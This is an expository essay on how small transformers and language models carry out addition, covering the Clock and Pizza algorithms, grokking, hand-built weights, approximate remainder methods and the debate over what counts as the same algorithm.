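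Many other networks contain circles of this kind. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them and calls the pattern a "robust empirical regularity". *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and confirms by intervention that the network needs the frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a model that receives two numbers as images and generates an image of their sum. Its MLP also contains products of sines and cosines.

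### From memorised answers to a general method

The network that added modulo 113 took time to learn the Clock. It soon got every training pair right, but did badly on the test pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this kind of late jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

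Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual, even though the jump looks like a sudden insight. At many points in training, they deleted the five frequencies and tested the network on the training pairs. They also deleted everything except those five.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not need the five frequencies because it had memorised the training answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them increasingly, although its test results hardly changed. Test results jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The Clock needs less total weight than a store of memorised answers, so it replaces them under constant shrinking.

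Nanda and colleagues saw grokking only with weight decay or some similar restraint, but *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports it in a simpler network trained without either. Nanda and colleagues also found that, with enough training data, networks improve on the training and test pairs at the same time, without the delay.

Grokking suggests that a network can be partly a lookup table and partly an algorithm. At 5,000 passes, this network had memorised every training answer and partly developed a general method, and its logits depended on both. It answered the training pairs correctly before, during and after the change, so nobody could have detected this mixture from those answers alone.

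### Writing the weights by hand

So far the Clock is a description of networks that already exist. Gromov showed that one can also use it to build a network without any training. The design has a single layer of neurons, each of which adds two input weights, one for a and one for b, and squares the result. Each neuron has a frequency and three phases (the starting angles of its waves), and its weights are:

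- for input a: cos(wa + φ₁)
- for input b: cos(wb + φ₂)
- for output c: cos(wc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The squaring does the multiplication that step 2 needs. The square of x + y contains the term 2xy, which here is

2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Multiplying the first term on the right by the output weight gives, among other terms, half of cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Because φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel, leaving the score from step 3. Every other term still contains phases. If the phases are random and different for each neuron, these other terms largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons, while the scores accumulate.

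This recipe works for any modulus, prime or not, and becomes more accurate as the number of neurons increases. Networks that Gromov trained in the ordinary way came close to it, with phases that nearly satisfied the condition on φ₃. They were more accurate than the handmade version with the same number of neurons, because training had arranged the phases better than random choice does. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds that a neuron from a network trained on a more complicated task matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly.

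The recipe also covers some other calculations, such as a² + b², but Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, which networks can also learn. Later researchers found that networks trained on multiplication use nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers are arranged by their exponents, multiplying them means adding the exponents, and a network trained to multiply modulo 113 does this with only a few frequencies. So when researchers find no simple procedure, they may just have looked at the numbers in an unhelpful way.

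### How training produces the waves

A formula for the weights doesn't explain how training arrives at them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies that process in networks with 512 neurons that add modulo 23. Any set of starting weights, even a random one, is a mixture of waves of all 11 possible frequencies, but after training each neuron has only one frequency.

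He and colleagues showed that the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of each other early in training. A frequency grows faster if its wave is already large and if the phases of its input and output weights match, and training also gradually aligns these phases. Because growth speeds up with size, the frequency with the best starting combination of size and phase match soon dominates the neuron. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency dominates at least one neuron.

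They also worked out what all these neurons compute together. In their network, a and b share the same input weights, so φ₁ = φ₂, and two of the unwanted terms in the square, which favour the answers 2a and 2b, lose their phases as well. If the frequencies and phases are evenly spread, the scores for 17 + 9 modulo 23 are proportional to 10.5 for 3, the right answer; 4.75 for 11 and for 18, which are twice 17 and twice 9 modulo 23; and −1 for each of the other twenty candidates. He and colleagues proved that the right answer gets the highest score for every pair, so the false peaks never change the output.

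Their explanation of grokking broadly agrees with Nanda and colleagues'. When they held back a quarter of the pairs from training, the frequencies no longer grew independently, and each neuron kept traces of the losing frequencies. Until weight decay removed these traces, they helped the network fit the training pairs but worsened its answers on the held-out pairs.

### The Clock against the conditions

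As a written procedure, the Clock easily qualifies as an algorithm. It has a fixed number of steps, and each is definite once someone has chosen the frequencies. Its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and it gives the correct sum modulo p for every pair. The proof above explains why this holds in general, based on the steps themselves. The infinite decimals of the cosines cause little trouble in practice. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer leads by 0.83, so two decimal places are plenty.

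The network looks up cosines in its table of initial states instead of calculating them, but schoolbook addition also relies on memorised facts, the sums of single digits. How much a method has to store matters more than whether it uses a table. The Clock needs 113 rows, one for each number, whereas a table of answers needs 12,769. The Clock compares badly with the schoolbook method, which needs the same 100 sums however long the numbers are. A network built to add modulo 113 needs new weights to add modulo 127, although the recipe for finding those weights stays the same.

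The Clock also scores every possible answer to choose one. This would be wasteful for a person with pencil and paper, but a network computes a logit for every answer anyway.

The evidence that the trained networks carry out this procedure is strong but not complete. About 5 per cent of the variation in the logits of the network trained on addition modulo 113 does not fit the formula. The network performs better when the formula replaces its logits, so it does not need the part that doesn't fit. There are also only 12,769 pairs, so every sum can be tested.

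Step 2 is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined 703 trained networks of each of four designs and argue that the Clock in its strict form "does not occur naturally in practice". In that form, the network has already added the angles by the time attention finishes, so the states at that point should lie on a circle. They found that the states fill a disc, as they would if the network had only added the two points for a and b. This was true even of a network that earlier researchers had published as an example of the Clock. The disc is typical of a rival method, the Pizza.

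Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues agree that the numbers start out on circles and that the logits again form roughly a circle, or at least a ring. Gromov's design also adds the two waves first, then squares the sum to get the product. So their objection is mainly about where in the network the multiplication happens. It weakens the claim that attention does the multiplication much more than the claim that the network as a whole adds angles.

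### Strange or natural

Millière and Buckner call the method a "clever algorithm". Many people are surprised that a network would use trigonometry to add whole numbers, while others think it is the obvious way to do this task.

People do something similar. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to work out the time five hours after nine o'clock. You can count up hour by hour, add and then subtract 12, remember the answer, or imagine the hour hand turning. The Clock does the last of these with coordinates instead of a picture. It is unhuman mainly because it uses several hands that turn at different speeds.

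There is also a mathematical reason to use waves for modular addition. The network receives each number as a row of 113 places, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 in the rest. Adding b slides the row along by b places, and whatever falls off the end comes back at the start. Sliding changes most patterns in complicated ways, but it changes only the phase of a wave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and points out that a few shared waves can therefore represent the whole addition table. Modular addition is about as simple as it can be when written in terms of waves. Fast methods for multiplying long numbers use the Fourier transform for much the same reason.

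But training will not necessarily find a simple solution, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They object that He and colleagues assume waves are the right terms for this task by describing the weights as waves from the beginning. Wang and colleagues start instead from the training data. For a fixed *a*, the data pair each *b* with the answer *a* places further on, so adding *a* amounts to a slide. They show that the early steps of training depend mainly on these slides, and that the waves follow because they are the patterns all slides have in common.

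Edelman and colleagues reach a similar result by looking at the end of training. They consider networks that square their inputs, as Gromov's does, and that separate right answers from wrong ones as widely as their total weight allows. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, all its weights must be waves. Training with mild weight decay tends towards such networks, so we should expect it to produce waves.

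All these explanations came after Nanda and colleagues had found the waves, and it is easy to call a result natural once you know it. This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues, who also used their method to predict which patterns a network would learn for a different operation, XOR, and then observed them.

Ordinary addition is a more serious difficulty. It also slides a 1 along a row, so if that were enough to make circles natural, networks should learn circles for ordinary sums too. But a network could add ordinary numbers more simply, by representing each one as a single quantity proportional to its size and adding the quantities. This doesn't work modulo 113, because 112 + 1 must return to 0, and the two ends of a straight line never meet. Perhaps the circle is natural because the numbers return to 0.

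Ordinary addition gives the same answers as modular addition when the modulus is larger than every sum, as when adding modulo 113 with no sum above 112. A network trained only on such sums has no examples in which a sum returns to 0, so a line fits its data as well as a circle does, and the mathematics of the task doesn't determine which it will learn. Language models learn mostly from ordinary sums, yet Kantamneni and Tegmark found angles in these models. The last digit of a number, at least, does go round in a circle, since it returns to 0 after every 9.

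## When two procedures are the same algorithm

Claiming that a network has learned the Clock requires some way of telling it apart from other algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had normal attention, and the other had attention fixed so that it always gave the two numbers being added equal weight. Both kinds learned to answer every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the networks with normal attention typically used the Clock. The others used a method they named the Pizza.

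### Averaging two points

Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock then adds their angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle.

A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The midpoints of 3 and 5 and of 2 and 6 both lie in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10. All three pairs add up to 8 on a 12-hour clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices. To find the sum, a network has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint is in.

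The algebra comes from two identities for adding cosines and sines:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)
sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Putting in x = wa and y = wb and halving both lines gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The point in the last bracket is on the circle, at half the angle of the sum. The number in front of it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre and depends only on the difference between a and b.

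The network still has to double the angle. Its neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. Two of them together can produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and absolute values are nearly enough to double an angle:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between opposite slices, which stand for the same sum. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives sin 2t in the same way, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in the Clock. The score of a candidate c from one frequency is then approximately

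|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor makes it less reliable on some pairs. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get such small scores that a slight error can change the answer.

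Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For example, 3 + 14 modulo 23 is 17, and the extra factor for this sum is 0.07 for k = 1 and 0.33 for k = 5. With these two frequencies, 17 leads the next candidate by only 0.10, compared with 0.83 in the Clock. Frequency k = 2 doubles every angle from k = 1, so points that were nearly opposite end up close together. Its factor is 0.99, and adding it raises the lead to 0.41.

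Zhong and colleagues saw this in a trained network with fixed attention. When they kept only one circle in its representation of the numbers, the network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. It needed six for a perfect score, and three of these had twice the frequency of the other three. A network with normal attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

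### Telling the Pizza from the Clock

One of Zhong and colleagues' measures for telling the methods apart uses the extra factor in the Pizza's scores. It compares the right answer's logit across pairs of a and b, and is near 0 if the logit depends mainly on the difference between them. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with normal attention scored 0.85.

They also calculated how a small change to the representation of a or b would affect a logit. In the Pizza the two effects should be the same, because the network uses only their average. In the Clock the effect of changing a depends on b. The two effects had a similarity of 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the other. They then isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation,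 and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and normal. Most of the networks with circles were clearly either Clocks or Pizzas, and the boundary between the two types was fairly sharp, though its position depended on the network's width. Some networks may be hybrids that use certain circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Normal attention doesn't guarantee a Clock, since a very wide network with normal attention learned the Pizza after several tries.

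Only about a third of their one-layer networks passed a test for circles. The rest showed lines or tangled curves, and the researchers suspected that these networks used further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues later found that such curves appear when a plot combines waves of two different frequencies. Each frequency still had its own circle, so the apparent difference in algorithm came from how the researchers had plotted the data.

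### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the neurons' outputs to establish that the neurons double the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how 512 neurons do this together. Each neuron has a phase φ on its input side and a phase of almost exactly 2φ in its output weights. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

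Yip and colleagues recognised this as numerical integration, the estimation of the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be the exact area over one full turn of φ:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles came within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact area. They trained 150 more networks to see if this was typical. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the error was below 10 per cent.

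Numerical integration and the Pizza are compatible descriptions of the same network, because the neurons carry out one step of the Pizza by numerical integration. However, Yip and colleagues also found that the complete logits of their main network match the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98 per cent of the variation explained against 86. This is because most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the contribution of the absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 85. So the network follows the steps of the Pizza but produces nearly the same scores as the Clock. Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle at a time, which would remove the second frequency and its correction.

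The networks with normal attention are also less distinct than they first seemed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found the Pizza's disc in a published Clock network, also found that the network's neurons are most active when a and b are close together, although dependence on the difference between a and b had been the main sign of a Pizza. They conclude that both designs carry out the same algorithm.

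Their conclusion relies on comparing the shapes formed by the networks' states. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the shape depends on the phases of the first-layer neurons. If each neuron uses the same phase for a as for b, the states fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They observed the torus only in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They treat both shapes as one class because a disc is a flattened torus, but someone who cared about the difference could count two algorithms.

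### Approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues go further and claim that Clocks, Pizzas and deeper networks all carry out a single "abstract algorithm", an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number by its remainders. A neuron can detect a remainder if the period of its wave divides the modulus. When adding modulo 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all multiples of 6. These multiples form a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

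Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave only nearly repeats. The neuron responds almost the same to 6 as to 0, slightly more weakly to 12, and so on. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a run of numbers like this, taken in equal steps in both directions from a starting point. The earlier example of 17 + 9 modulo 23 contains one. With k = 5, the closest rivals of the right answer, 3, were 12 and 17, which are 9 away from it in either direction.

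In the abstract algorithm, the network has neurons for a few frequencies, and each neuron raises the scores of the candidate answers in one approximate coset. The correct answer is in the approximate cosets that get this increase at every frequency, so it has the highest total score. The exact theorem works similarly, but only one number belongs to all the cosets, so there is no need to compare totals.

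The slow growth in the number of frequencies, mentioned earlier, follows the logarithm of the modulus n. A wrong answer gets nearly as much support as the right one only if it lies close to it on all the circles at once. With each extra circle, chosen at random, this becomes less likely by some factor, so the probability shrinks exponentially. There are only n − 1 wrong answers, so a multiple of log n circles is enough to make it unlikely that any of them comes close. In the formula behind the earlier figures, m frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm with probability at least ρ if

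m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance of a lead of about 0.16m, this simplifies to m > ln n, where ln n is 4.1 for n = 59 and 8.5 for n = 4,999. The derivation uses an approximation of the cosine that is accurate only near its peak, but experiments support the result. In networks trained on moduli up to 4,999, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

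McCracken and colleagues point out that the exact theorem also splits a problem into at most about log n parts, because a number has few prime factors. This is weak evidence of a connection, since the theorem can't split a prime modulus at all, yet networks trained on one still use several frequencies. Stronger evidence is that networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

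The larger difficulty is that the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. Any wave is positive on about half the numbers, and those numbers always form such a run. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem. The claim that all these networks share an algorithm therefore means little more than that the networks combine waves of a few frequencies. This weaker claim could still have been false, and McCracken and colleagues tested it by replacing neurons with fitted waves. The networks' accuracy remained at 100 per cent under a wide range of training settings. One-layer networks without a learned table of initial states, such as Gromov's, are an exception because they use all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies.

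McCracken and colleagues use breadth-first search to explain what they mean by an abstract algorithm. On an underground map, breadth-first search visits every station one stop from the start, then every station two stops away, and so on. One programmer might write it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled code could look very different, but both programs are breadth-first search.

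This works because the choice doesn't change the order of the stations. If a programmer used a stack instead, which returns the most recently added station first, the program would follow one line to its end before trying another. That is depth-first search, which computer scientists consider a different algorithm. So whether a small change in how a program stores its data changes the algorithm depends on what the change does to the intermediate results.

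In the Clock, adding the angles for 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 leads to the same point, while in the Pizza the two sums lead to midpoints at different distances from the centre. If these points count as intermediate results, the Clock and the Pizza are as different as the two kinds of search. They are the same only if we divide the work into larger steps, such as placing the numbers on circles, scoring the candidates for each circle and adding up the scores.

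### Attempts to define sameness

The same problem arises for ordinary programs. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that algorithms cannot be defined as classes of equivalent programs, because no suitable equivalence relation exists. Such a definition seems natural because people usually think of an algorithm as something that many programs can share. The paper responds to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a formal definition of algorithm but listed the problem among those that were "probably pie-in-the-sky".

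An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Everyday judgements of sameness may not be transitive. In a series of a hundred networks leading from a Pizza to a Clock, each with slightly more normal attention than the one before, few people would say that the algorithm changed between one network and the next, yet the last network would use a different algorithm from the first. The sharp boundary that Zhong and colleagues found makes this example less troubling, but any hybrids near the boundary would still be hard to classify.

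Whether two procedures count as the same also depends on what people want to know. A carry-lookahead adder finds the same carries as the schoolbook method. A teacher might see it as the same method in a different order, while an engineer who chose it for its speed would not. Gurevich and Huggins make a similar point in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, where they examine in what sense two algorithms that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport had proved equivalent are equivalent, and in what sense they are not.

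Middelburg is more optimistic. *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm* defines three equivalence relations. Any acceptable relation must lie between two of them, and Middelburg thinks the third, which lies between them, is probably the right one. Limits like these would be useful even if no single relation is right, because they would rule out definitions that are clearly too strict or too loose.

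In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every neural network that implements one also implements the other. This definition doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm first. Nobody can examine all such networks, so they test for equivalence with samples, making variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If a network's internal states are no more similar to its own variants' states than to another network's, they count the two networks as sharing an interpretation.

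They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. These results suggest that sameness can be a matter of degree, which an equivalence relation does not allow.

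Sun and Toneva also proved that the level of description has to be fixed in advance. If two networks counted as the same whenever they matched at some level, then any two networks with the same outputs would be the same, because any network can be described as one step from question to answer. Column addition would then be the same algorithm as counting up, and both would be the same as a list of answers. This is why Sun and Toneva use the word "interpretations", which include a chosen level, and avoid the word "algorithm".

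### One network at several levels

Even if sameness depends on the level of description, there are better reasons for choosing some levels than others. Two Clock networks with different frequencies use waves that are not combinations of each other, so a direct comparison of internal states like Sun and Toneva's would probably find little in common. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by renumbering. Multiplying every number by k, modulo a prime, turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency 1. It also keeps every sum correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). For a single circle, the frequency depends only on how we label the numbers, which is a good reason to ignore it. No such relabelling turns a Pizza into a Clock, because the Pizza's scores would still depend on the difference between a and b.

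Once the level of description is fixed, experiments can test whether two networks match. Yip and colleagues' network can be described as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a whole, a Pizza within each circle and a numerical integration among its neurons. These descriptions are compatible because each one adds details that the previous one leaves out. "Clock" and "Pizza" conflict when both are meant to describe how a network combines two points on the same circle, so researchers could use measurements to argue about them and had to correct some of their conclusions.

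So a network can have one algorithm at a given level, although a hybrid may not fit any algorithm neatly. Speaking of "the algorithm" without specifying the level is misleading, whether we are describing a network or a person. For example, two pupils may both add in columns, but one writes down the carries and the other remembers them. Most teachers would say they use the same method, while a psychologist studying memory might not. Nobody concludes from this that the pupils have no algorithm, and the disagreement over Clocks and Pizzas is no reason to conclude that the networks have none.

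The level of description affects what we can predict. If we know only that a network combines a few waves, we can expect it to need more frequencies as the modulus grows, but we can't say which sums it is more likely to get wrong. If we know that it uses the Pizza procedure, we can predict that if we remove circles, its answers will get worse first for pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the remaining circles.

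## Heuristics, lookup tables and the dispute over language models

Clocks and Pizzas come from small networks trained only on modular addition. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and it could end up with stored answers, rules of thumb, a general method or a mixture of these. Researchers studying GPT-J and similar models disagree about both what mechanisms the models use and what to call them.

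### Telling a table, a heuristic and an algorithm apart

A lookup table is a stored list of inputs and their answers, which a system consults without further calculation. A heuristic is a simple rule that favours some answers on some inputs but does not determine the answer by itself. For 36 + 59, the rule "even plus odd is odd" eliminates half the candidate answers. This rule is always correct, although "heuristic" in everyday use suggests a rule that sometimes fails. It counts as a heuristic because it leaves so many answers possible. An algorithm for addition has definite steps, works over a stated range, and gives the sum for a reason that holds across that range.

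Damage affects lookup tables, collections of heuristics and step-by-step algorithms differently, so ablation can help distinguish them. Deleting the row for 36 + 59 from a table destroys that one sum and leaves 36 + 58 intact. Deleting the parity rule from a large collection of heuristics makes many sums a little less certain, and some of them may come out wrong by one. If a pupil who adds column by column forgets how to carry, every sum with a carry goes wrong and all the others stay right.

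In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of a lookup table, a machine that can keep up a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however good its replies, so one cannot tell from a system's behaviour whether it is intelligent.

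An arithmetical version would list every sum of two numbers with up to 25 digits. It would need about as many rows as the Earth has atoms, and it would contain the correct answer to any sum a person is likely to ask for. The machine does follow an algorithm, but only for searching the list, and that algorithm would work equally well on a list of wrong sums. The answers are right because whoever compiled the list made them right. A table is practical for smaller numbers. The 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would fit easily into GPT-J's six billion weights, so size alone doesn't rule out a table.

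A method can use a stored table and still be an algorithm. In column addition, the entry for 6 + 9 is used in every column where those digits meet, however long the numbers are, whereas each row in a list like Block's can be used for only one question.

A method can also consist of if-then rules and still be an algorithm. Column addition is a set of 200 such rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. For example, if the digits are 6 and 9 and nothing was carried, write 5 and carry 1. Gurevich proved that any sequential algorithm can be expressed as a finite set of if-then rules, applied repeatedly.

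Each of these rules settles a digit, whereas a heuristic only favours some answers. But rules that only favour answers can also add up to an algorithm. Suppose a program adds two numbers below 100 by giving points to candidate answers. Two rules give a point to every even number if the sum is even, or to every odd number if it is odd. Five rules do the same for the remainder after division by 5, and twenty for the ranges 0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 190–199. For 36 + 59, points go to the odd numbers, the multiples of 5 and the numbers from 90 to 99, and only 95 gets all three. A short proof shows that this works for every sum: each range of ten contains exactly one number with a given parity and a given remainder after division by 5. The 27 rules therefore replace a table of 10,000 rows, although none of them settles an answer by itself.

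To apply a rule for sums between 90 and 99, the network must still determine that the sum is in that range, which is already a good part of the work of adding.

### The case for a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism they found a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B most closely, using the four basic operations on numbers up to 300. In the circuit that accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance, three attention components that serve all four operations each copy the first number, the operation or the second number to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs from about layer 16 onwards then produce the answer there. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the network's state succeeds only from that layer on.

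The circuit still gets its answers right when only the 200 most important neurons in each MLP layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, vary with the problem and the rest are held at their average activations. Different operations rely on partly different neurons. For each important neuron, the researchers plotted its activation against the two numbers in the problem and checked which answers it promotes. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. An addition neuron most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259.

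They drew up a list of rule types from these plots. A neuron might respond to a range, a remainder, a pattern of digits (such as a 5 in the tens place) or two identical numbers. For division, the list also included a type that promotes a few unrelated results. If a rule covered 500 problems, for example, a neuron matched it when the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

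They then tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In the first experiment they switched off all the neurons of one rule type and compared problems that the rule covers with problems it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on the others. In the second experiment they took a single problem, listed the rules that ought to apply to it, and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

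Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less, in total, to the logit of the correct answer. The difference and the sample were both small, so this is modest evidence that errors come from weak support for the right answer rather than from missing rules.

Their argument that none of this amounts to an algorithm has roughly these parts:

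1. An algorithm for arithmetic is a robust procedure that carries over to new problems, as column addition does.
2. A small set of neurons in the later layers produces nearly all the model's correct answers.
3. Each of these neurons follows a simple, memorised rule that covers only some problems.
4. The rules are unrelated, and the answer comes from adding up their effects in no particular order.
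5. No other mechanism does the arithmetic alongside them.
6. The combination fails on some problems, which a robust procedure would not do.

They conclude that the models have no arithmetic algorithm. They also conclude that the models haven't memorised the answers, since each rule covers many problems.

The second premise has good experimental support. To test the fifth, Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during its training. They found that the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. At every stage they checked, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and they conclude that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely. The result does count against a *separate* mechanism, but switching off the heuristic neurons would be just as destructive if they were themselves the parts of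 an algorithm.

That possibility is the main problem for premises 3 and 4. If the network whose weights Gromov wrote by hand is set up to add modulo 66, with 11 among its frequencies, a neuron with that frequency is most active when the two numbers leave certain remainders after division by 6, and it promotes answers with the matching remainder. Someone who examined it alone would probably classify it as a remainder neuron. Switching it off would do most harm to the sums it responds to, no single neuron would determine an answer, and the neurons' effects could be added in any order. Yet a single formula generates all the weights and explains why the correct answer gets the highest score.

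Every neuron in Gromov's network follows one pattern, while the neurons of Llama3-8B respond to many kinds of ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and nobody has a formula that generates them all. This is a better reason than the ablations to treat the two networks differently. But labelling neurons one at a time is a poor way to find a pattern that appears only across many of them.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by what people can recognise, and that researchers "often impose human abstractions onto models". One neuron can fit several types. For example, the neuron that promotes 250 to 259 counts as a detector of results from 240 to 270, of results from 250 to 300, and of a 5 in the tens place. A neuron whose activation rises and falls smoothly every five numbers could also be mistaken for a yes-or-no rule about remainders.

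### The case for a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent a single number. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regular repetition in its states after the first layer. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. The states also contained a part that grew roughly in proportion to the number, at least up to 99. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens, and proposed that the state for a number *a* is a fixed mixture of nine quantities:

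a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. A number's angle on each circle gives a remainder, and its height gives its size. The numbers 36 and 136 share an angle on each of the four circles, so only the height distinguishes them.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched the helix's approximation of a number's state into the network in place of the real state. At the best layer, the real state raised the logit of the right answer by 8.3, the helix raised it by 7.2, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

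They then followed the sum through the network. In their account, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign, MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. With all other neurons held at their averages, about 4,600 neurons, 1 per cent of the total, were enough to get 80 per cent of the test problems right. The researchers fitted each neuron's input with waves of the four periods in a, b and a + b, plus straight-line terms. When they replaced the real values with the fitted ones, the network kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values.

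The Clock has to multiply waves for one number by waves for the other, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this multiplication in the models. They suppose that the models use the angle-addition identities, but say they do not know the exact mechanism. This gap is serious because the Clock and the Pizza differ at this step. Their observations of GPT-J support the broader claim that the model adds using angles, but don't show how it combines them. Many separate rules could also connect the helices at the start to the helix at the end.

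The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which is much better at addition than the other two models. The helix for the sum accounted for less of its behaviour, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms.

Their work helps explain why a model would use circles even for ordinary sums, which it could add along a straight line. When they tried this with GPT-J's own states, a line fitted them almost perfectly, yet adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on a line of a hundred are so close together that a slight error turns 95 into 94, whereas on a circle with a period of 2 they are on opposite sides.

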